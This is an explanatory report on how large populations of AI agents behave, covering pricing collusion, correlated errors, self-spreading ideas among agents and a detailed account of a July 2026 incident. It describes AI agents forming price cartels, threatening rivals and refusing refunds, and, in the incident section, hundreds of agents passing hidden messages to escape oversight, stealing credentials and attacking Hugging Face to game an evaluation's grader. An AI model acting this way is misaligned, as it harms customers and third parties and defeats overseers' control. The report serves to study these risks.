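The time of open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, is also a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, or about 18 per project. If a maintainer needed two hours to check and repair each flaw, all 266 would take more than 13 working weeks. Anthropic had the agents review one another's findings and used another agent to reject invalid or duplicate reports, which would spare maintainers some wasted effort. But correct reports still take time to handle, and agents can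 produce reports much faster than a project can recruit people to read them.

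## Collusion that nobody ordered

When too many companies enter a market, they lose money and their customers benefit from low prices. Agents that set prices could remove that benefit by learning not to undercut one another. Economists call this tacit collusion if it keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The agents' owners might never have asked for it and might not know about it.

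### Why more sellers should mean less collusion

Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 to make, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If everyone charges $2, any seller can take the whole market by charging $1.99. The others have to cut their prices too, and the price falls until it is close to $1. In this model, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, two sellers are enough to eliminate nearly all profit.

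Repetition changes the result because sellers can punish a price cut later. Suppose all n sellers charge the price a monopolist would choose, which earns them a total of π per period. If anyone undercuts, they all charge cost forever afterwards. Let δ (delta) be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. A seller that keeps its price high earns π/n in every period, which is worth

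(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)].

A seller that undercuts by a penny earns almost the whole π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as good if π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a weight of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99. Each extra seller shrinks everyone's share of the high profits, but the reward for cheating stays the same. In this theory, having many agents protects customers, which counts against the worry that larger populations of agents are more dangerous.

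Fast software weakens this protection, because δ rises as periods get shorter. Suppose sellers value profit a year from now at 90% of profit today. If they change prices once a year, at most ten of them can collude. If they notice a price cut and respond within a day, δ is about 0.9997 and the limit rises to about 3,500 sellers, and if they respond within an hour, it rises to about 83,000.

But the condition only shows when collusion is possible. Charging cost in every period is also an equilibrium, so sellers who want high prices have to settle on a high price without discussing it and trust each other to keep to it. That probably gets harder as the number of sellers grows, no matter how quickly they can respond to each other.

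### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could do this. They put two programs in a simulated market and told them nothing about it. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores for every action in every situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the last period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 pairs, and so 3,375 scores. After each period, a program updated the score of the price it had just charged:

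new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next period).

In the main experiment α was 0.15, so each new result counted for 15% of the score, and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the highest-scoring price.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, ending each one once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopolist's, the programs averaged 85%. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When they removed the programs' memory or gave future profit no weight,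 so that punishment couldn't work, profits fell most of the way to the competitive level.

The average fell from 85% to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes another experiment in which profits fell quickly as firms were added but were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms. More sellers helped customers, though less than the simplest theory of price competition predicts.

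The strongest criticism is that the programs take far too long to learn to collude. At one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay by noting that a program can't learn to collude with a rival that is still choosing prices at random, because that rival doesn't punish anyone. Firms could train their programs in advance, but Calvano and colleagues found that this only partly works. When they paired trained programs with new partners, profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale, then recovered in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

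*Artificial Collusion* adds that competitors would have to adopt the same algorithm, start it at the same time and give it the same settings, even though other pricing rules do better. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate that closely.

High prices might also be a mistake rather than a strategy. Abada and Lambin (2020) studied programs that trade stored electricity, and showed that apparent collusion could come from too little experimenting. The programs in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) never learn how much they could gain by undercutting their rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, accepts that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause matters for predicting what better agents will do. Better learners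 should stop making the mistake, but they might become better at punishing price cuts. The punishments in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment suggest that the high prices there were more than a mistake.

In any case, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely to set prices.

### Petrol stations and language models

The evidence from German petrol stations is more realistic because it comes from a market with real customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software simply predicted demand better, a station should have gained from it whatever its rivals used. The pattern therefore fits collusion, but outsiders can't check the software's strategy because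 firms rarely disclose how it works.

German drivers choose among a few nearby stations, so the n that matters is the number of local rivals, not the number of stations in the country. Likewise, a billion agents could be spread over millions of small markets with two or three sellers each, and collude in many of them.

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning does. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in nearly the same simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or reveal that the rival was also an AI.

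The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume charged about $1.69 on average. Agents reminded instead that profit was the main goal charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion.

To find out what kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Concern about price wars therefore contributed to the high prices, but the changes are too small to account for all of the difference.

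In theory, a seller that cares less about the future should collude less, but telling the agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference to their prices. With that instruction, the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all may have led the agents to consider it more.

Newer models also show this tendency. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents with the profit-focused prompt charged $1.79 on average. Their profits were roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, whereas GPT-4's had been close to the monopoly level.

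### More sellers and mixed models

Keppo and colleagues used copies of a DeepSeek model as sellers and varied the number of sellers. They told each copy to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's. They ran each version ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. The table compares their results with those of the Q-learning programs.

| Sellers | Minimum δ if products are identical | Q-learning: profit gain (100% = monopoly) | Language models: price above competitive level |
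|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | not tested | 3% |

With δ at 0.95, all these groups were patient enough to collude, so the condition doesn't explain why the five language models failed. Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to uncertainty about what rivals would do, and the agents' written reasoning became more defensive as sellers were added. Five sellers might also have colluded given more time, since two took 195 rounds to settle on a high price and four took 542. The percentages appear to use $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the baseline for every group. Competition among five sellers would normally push the price lower, so the five models may have been overcharging by more than 3%.

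Differences between two sellers often weakened collusion. Prices were 10% above the competitive level if one agent optimized only for the current round, and 7% above it if one had no access to its rival's past prices. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a high price. But pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large ones, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. A market in which some firms pay for a better version of the same model may therefore be no safer for customers.

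### Private channels and cartels

Sellers who can message each other don't have to guess what their rivals will do. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

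When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than the agreed minimum prices. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they were competing fiercely, and Anthropic's account doesn't give the prices the agents matched.

The simulation mentioned earlier, in which Claude formed cartels, was Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude also threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Since a change in training was enough to stop this behavior, it seems to have depended more on how Anthropic trained the model than on how many agents were competing. Anderson notes that, apart from some basic tests for Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers'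 system cards. A developer that doesn't run it could easily miss such a change in behavior.

Removing an official channel may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents made their own message board in the July 2026 incident.

### Whether copies can collude in larger groups

Copies of one model might escape the limit on numbers by reasoning alike. Suppose an agent believes that its copies will reach the same decision in the same round. It can't then expect to take the whole market with a price cut, because the others would cut their prices too. Let r be the probability it gives to all of them making the same cut at once. Cutting now earns an expected rπ/n + (1 − r)π, and the condition for collusion becomes

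δ ≥ 1 − 1 / [r + n(1 − r)].

If r is 0, this reduces to the original condition. If r is 0.9, a hundred copies need a weight of about 0.91 to collude, the same as 11 independent sellers. If r is 1, any number of copies can collude.

This requires an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, and none of these pricing experiments shows agents doing so. A prompt to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did can lead agents to do something similar, and it helped the agents in the fishing simulation. If a developer added such a prompt to make a pricing agent considerate, the agent might collude more.

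So far, the evidence mostly suggests that similarity between agents is not enough to produce collusion. Keppo and colleagues' five sellers were copies of one model and still failed to keep prices up. Similar reasoning can also end cooperation as suddenly as it can start it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. The agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to betray one another at the same moment.

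The largest group of language models in these pricing experiments is Anthropic's eight sellers with a private channel. Nobody has shown that a hundred separate agents can keep prices high, with or without such a channel. A hundred sellers could keep prices high more easily by letting one company's software set all their prices, because there would be only one decision maker.

### What competition law covers

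Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between competitors, and usually tolerates high prices that each firm chose independently. Calvano and colleagues explain that this tolerance rests partly on the belief that tacit collusion is extremely difficult for people. If it is easy for AI agents, firms could overcharge customers without breaking the law. Fish and colleagues give the example of merchants who ask a chatbot whether it would collude, are told it wouldn't, and use it in good faith. The chatbot might still keep prices high.

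Recent legal changes mainly concern software or data that competitors share. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits businesses from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes such cases harder to dismiss early. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data and recommends prices. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage, whose software recommends rents, from basing those recommendations on competitors' current private data. Keppo and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, since prices fell when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices.

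None of these measures clearly covers two shops whose separate agents read the other's public prices and stop undercutting each other. Even if both shops use the same model, California's law requires a conspiracy or coercion. Agents that agree on minimum prices in private messages leave better evidence, but a court would have to decide whether their owners had made an agreement. Companies can't count on leniency, since Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

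A ban on pricing software would also have drawbacks. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports evidence that such software can make rents fall faster in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could also obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. Regulators could never do this with a human manager. But the test would have to reproduce the number of sellers, the software the firm's rivals use and any way the agents can exchange messages. An agent tested against one copy of itself could look more dangerous than it would be among five sellers, and a test without a private channel could miss a cartel.

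## How errors and bad ideas spread through a population

Many agents can make the same mistake for two reasons. They may be so similar that the same situation leads each of them into it, or one agent may make the mistake and pass it on. The two causes need different remedies. Blocking messages between agents stops them from passing on a mistake, but it doesn't help when a thousand agents have all read the same misleading web page.

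### Agents that fail alike

Suppose n agents each forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity, and a company averages their forecasts. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average error is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

Averaging k unrelated agents would give a variance of σ²/k. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of independent agents:

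k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents or a million provide only about as much information as ten independent ones, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

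Correlated errors also weaken the common practice of having one agent check another. If each agent is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in one case out of 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, this happens about 11 times as often.

As with the overloads described earlier, similarity between agents leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes bad days worse. If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, ten fail on an average day. The standard deviation is about three if their failures are independent, and about 32 if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.1. A hospital's staff could probably cover for ten failed agents every day, but not for a hundred on one day. Correlated failure is therefore a population-level failure only where losing many agents at once does more damage than losing the same number a few at a time.

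Experiments at Anthropic suggest that copies of a model can behave very much alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When researchers asked another group to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they were able to compare notes.

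A shared preference for certain names is mostly harmless, and these results don't give a value of ρ for serious mistakes. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

Even different models can fail together if they share an environment. Anderson points out that many agents inside an AI company work on the same codebase, and many elsewhere read the same websites. Something in that code or on those websites could trigger bad behaviour in every agent that came across it, even if none of them had a lasting harmful goal. Evidence that a model doesn't pursue such goals would therefore give little reassurance about this risk. Anderson recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

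### Whom agents believe

Whether one agent's mistake spreads depends partly on how other agents treat its reports. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lying increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

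In another test, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

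Making agents more suspicious would help them resist the lying scout, but it would also make them more likely to ignore a lone colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic notes that human institutions avoid this problem by treating sources differently. For example, courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a better model can apparently tell the two situations apart to some extent.

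### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If an infected agent meets c others and converts each with probability p, then

R = c × p.

An outbreak grows if R, the average number of new cases each case causes, is above one, and dies out if R is below one. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth generation has 259 new cases if R is 1.1 and 35 if it is 0.9. A shrinking outbreak can still do damage, since with R at 0.9 there would be about 1,000 cases in total, including the first 100, before it ended.

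Contagion changes agents that people are already running, so it doesn't require new ones. Population size isn't in the formula for R, so a larger population raises R only if each agent interacts with more others. An outbreak can, however, reach more agents in a larger population.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread among agents this way. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes agents that adopt it to pass it on. They used a language model to rewrite messages over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. Then they gave these messages to one member of a team of six programming agents, or to the first agent in a chain. Agents in the chain met in pairs and remembered only what they had saved to files.

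Some ideas spread easily among agents. For example, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents set aside their programming work and began designing software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones. In the programming team, agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the belief that AI should dominate people, but those running Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did not.

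The chains give rough values for p when the message asked agents to take an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. Agents that added the message to their standing instructions converted 55% of the agents they met. Those that saved it elsewhere converted 17%, mostly because they failed to bring it up again. R would exceed one if each agent in the first group met two others, or each agent in the second group met six.

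The idea often changed as it spread. A message about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. Such changes could weaken a harmful idea, but a monitor searching for the original wording might also miss later versions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune to them, even when the researchers evolved new messages to get around it. Some warned agents talked infected ones out of the idea. If a warning works perfectly, owners can stop an outbreak from growing by warning a share of 1 − 1/R of the agents, which is two-thirds if R is 3.

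Mind viruses spread less easily outside these chains. Agents were more distrustful when messages came through a simulated social network, and the same method failed to produce a successful mind virus there. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at mind viruses, but none was very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

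Other routes may be harder to block. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents could pass misaligned goals to later agents through stored memory, and that auditing or removing the memory reduced this but didn't stop it. Anderson also cites work on agents that influence one another through associations hidden in ordinary text, which would be hard for a filter to recognise.

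### Conventions and committed minorities

Some ideas can't spread one contact at a time, because they are useful only if others already share them. For example, an agent gains nothing by being the first to drive on the left. The spread of such conventions depends on how large a share of the population has to change before the rest follow.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how conventions form among LLM agents, using a game in which two agents at a time each pick a name, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 also settled on one.

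The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have. When a Llama 3.1 agent with no history had to choose between the letters M and Q, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third round, it picked M 56% of the time, because agents responded differently to the same pattern of wins and losses depending on which letter had won. Further rounds strengthened this harmless preference.

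Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name from the group's. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. The 2% came from groups of 48, or one agent per group.

Agents in a real population interact with some agents much more than with others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents using the recorded response patterns of four models. On a network where a few agents had many connections, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% of the population when it held the best-connected positions, 16% when its positions were random, and 35% when it held the worst-connected ones. For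 most models, conventions were easier to overturn on a network than in a population where any agent could meet any other. Tests that let any agent meet any other can therefore make a population look more robust than it is.

Size can also make agreement harder. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and asked it to choose again. If d is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B, the chance that an agent picks A is roughly

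½[1 + tanh(βd)].

β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the group has chosen A, an agent with a β of 1 picks A about 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3.5 picks it 80% of the time. A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above a threshold of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, but in most models β fell as groups grew. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents stopped agreeing at about 30 agents and groups of GPT-4o agents at about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested.

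These models are more than two years old, and more capable ones tended to agree in larger groups, so today's models can probably agree in larger groups still. De Marzo warns in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that well-behaved agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment doesn't show this happening, because neither option was right or harmful and the agents had no reason to resist the majority.

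Agreement also says little about whether a choice is good. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls one cause "memetic drift": an agent picks a word at random, another treats that choice as evidence, and the accident builds into a consensus. In small groups the winner is largely a matter of luck. In large groups the accidents cancel out, and a slight bias decides the result. Tanaka estimates the chance that the favoured word wins as

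1 / [1 + exp(−mNh/α)],

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of words in each message, h is the bias and α (alpha) is how far an agent moves towards what it hears. If m is 1, h is 0.005 and α is 0.5, the favoured word wins 52% of the time with eight agents and more than 99.9% of the time with 800. GPT-4o agents followed the same pattern when they chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight agents, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat".

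### The July 2026 incident

In the largest known case of agents drawing one another into harmful behaviour, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account is Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members at METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

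According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for one another in May, when researchers gave them training tasks that should have been impossible. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, and it erased the old messages when it replaced the affected system.

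After approving a restart on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on the evening of July 8 an agent with an impossible task left a message where others could find it, asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

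Most of these agents were looking for a way to appear to have passed the test, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems held clues about how it was graded. On July 11, after one agent reported a way in, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all. Many agents stopped running early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

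#### Why agents joined or held back

The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Access or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
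| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of them therefore joined at least partly because the attack served a goal they already had. Some agents also used the example of others as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it."

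Persuasion was more visible when agents asked others to make sacrifices. Some had the job of finding agents that had almost used up their computing budgets and recruiting them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it seems to have gone ahead. A single coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Passaro and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a well-connected agent could have far more influence, good or bad, than an ordinary one.

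Very few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. The agent that objected had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead.

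#### A mistake the group shared

The agents' main project was based on an error. They concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that a grader would read their records to check how they had reached each answer, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. The investigators understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

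The group corrected some of its other mistakes. When agents guessed wrongly about why their computers kept restarting, others reported counterexamples, and the group dropped the theory. The belief about the grader was much harder to test, because an agent normally stopped running when it submitted an answer and couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

#### How much was contagion

Over 90% of the board's active agents joined the attack, but this figure may exaggerate how contagious the idea was because those agents were not a random sample. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, about 6% reached the board. The agents were also very alike. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a single research model, and many had an impossible task. Some would probably have tried similar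 things alone. To separate contagion from similarity, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate.

On a message board, unlike in the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, one post can reach every reader at once, so an idea can spread without a long series of retellings. Blocking the board would have cut off most of the agents' communication, whereas warning each agent might have had little effect on those that already knew the attack was wrong.

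The test conditions were unusual too. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days, and OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's usual filters for hacking requests to measure the model's full ability. The research model wasn't meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that impossible tasks seem to have motivated the cheating, and that agents spent considerably more time on the board discussing the hardest ones. Most companies' agents don't work under these conditions, although many will be given a task they can't complete.

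According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to one another. The investigators did not examine this. Something similar has happened at least once with another company's model, Mythos 5. Anderson reports that copies of it used public code repositories to coordinate between test runs during security testing by AISI.

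#### Limits of the inquiry

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from July 7 to 13. Their scope did not include the earlier episodes in training, the company's safeguards or the origin of the behaviour. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, though the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

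The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The copies often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the classification of the agents' reasons for acting carefully. That classification is also based on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain why they acted.

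OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their saying so. In a footnote to METR's edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. OpenAI's own report can't settle what the agents were thinking because it quotes almost none of their reasoning, as the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains.

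## Whether many modest agents add up to one powerful one

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had shared, and Anderson suggests that the attack might have failed without this sharing. If modest agents can pool their abilities well enough, a crowd of them could be as dangerous as a superintelligence. Measuring how well they do this is hard because a group usually uses much more computing than a single agent.

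### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills, none of them generally intelligent. In their example, no single agent can write a financial report. Agent A divides the work and later combines the results. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Drexler's AI services would divide work similarly.

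Agents already specialise to some extent because developers surround a model with software for a particular job, which can make it better at that job and worse at others. Common protocols let one agent find another and hand it work. Agents can also exchange information faster than a company's employees, and a coordinator can deal with every agent directly instead of through layers of managers. But if connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to appear.

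Delegation helps only if the agents gain more from specialising than they lose in handing work over. Suppose a report has four steps and a single agent gets each one right 80% of the time, so it produces a correct report 41% of the time. Four specialists that are each 95% reliable would produce a correct report 81% of the time if every handover were perfect. If each of four handovers garbles something important 5% of the time, they succeed 66% of the time, still much more often than the single agent. But a single agent that is also 95% reliable at each step would succeed 81% of the time, more often than the team.

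Unlike a single AGI, a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, because its skills could build up gradually across many owners. It could also improve suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, the program that splits up tasks and chooses an agent for each part. Even if people did some of the work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the system a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

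One proposed way to recognise a group that amounts to one powerful agent is to look for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also look for agents that settle into lasting, closely connected clusters. It is hard to establish that no member could do a task alone, because an agent that fails in an hour might succeed with the group's whole budget.

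### One agent and many at equal cost

A simple way to use more computation with one model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. The attempts never communicate, so any improvement comes from having more of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of groups of agents that do communicate. Of 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated answers. On average, groups scored about four percentage points below a single model that had repeated attempts or a matched budget.

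In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, one of the nine studies, debate made a group of five agents less accurate. A majority vote among the agents before they debated got 74.7% of questions right, while the group got 71.5% after debating. Debate would appear to help if compared only with a single run, which got 67.0% right on average.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains how this can happen with a simple model. Let p be the share of agents that have the right answer. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. The expected change in p is

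(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative if p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The model assumes that a and b don't depend on how many agents are already right, which is unrealistic, but it shows why abler agents may gain less from talking.

Talking is also expensive. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the cost in single answers is

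KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a question and answer together. If questions and answers are equally long, r is 0.5. Five agents debating for two rounds then cost as much as 20 single answers, and 50 agents cost as much as 1,325.

If every agent has read the same material, discussion can't give the group new information, although it may help the agents think. Groups have more to gain when their members hold different evidence, as agents with different owners usually would, but they don't always use it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents running an open-weight model debated with the evidence split between them and did worse than random guessing among four options. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much better on a similar test, so this weakness may not last.

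In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents equal numbers of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat the groups. Tran and Kiela expected groups to become competitive if a single agent made poor use of the text it was given, or if the groups could use more tokens.

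Most of these tests involve answering questions, whereas a patchwork AGI would have to act. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures on work such as browsing the web and repairing software, with matched computing budgets. Teams ranged from performing 81% better than a single agent in financial analysis to 70% worse in planning. Financial analysis divides easily into separate parts, as in the example of agents A to D, but each step of a plan depends on the steps before it.

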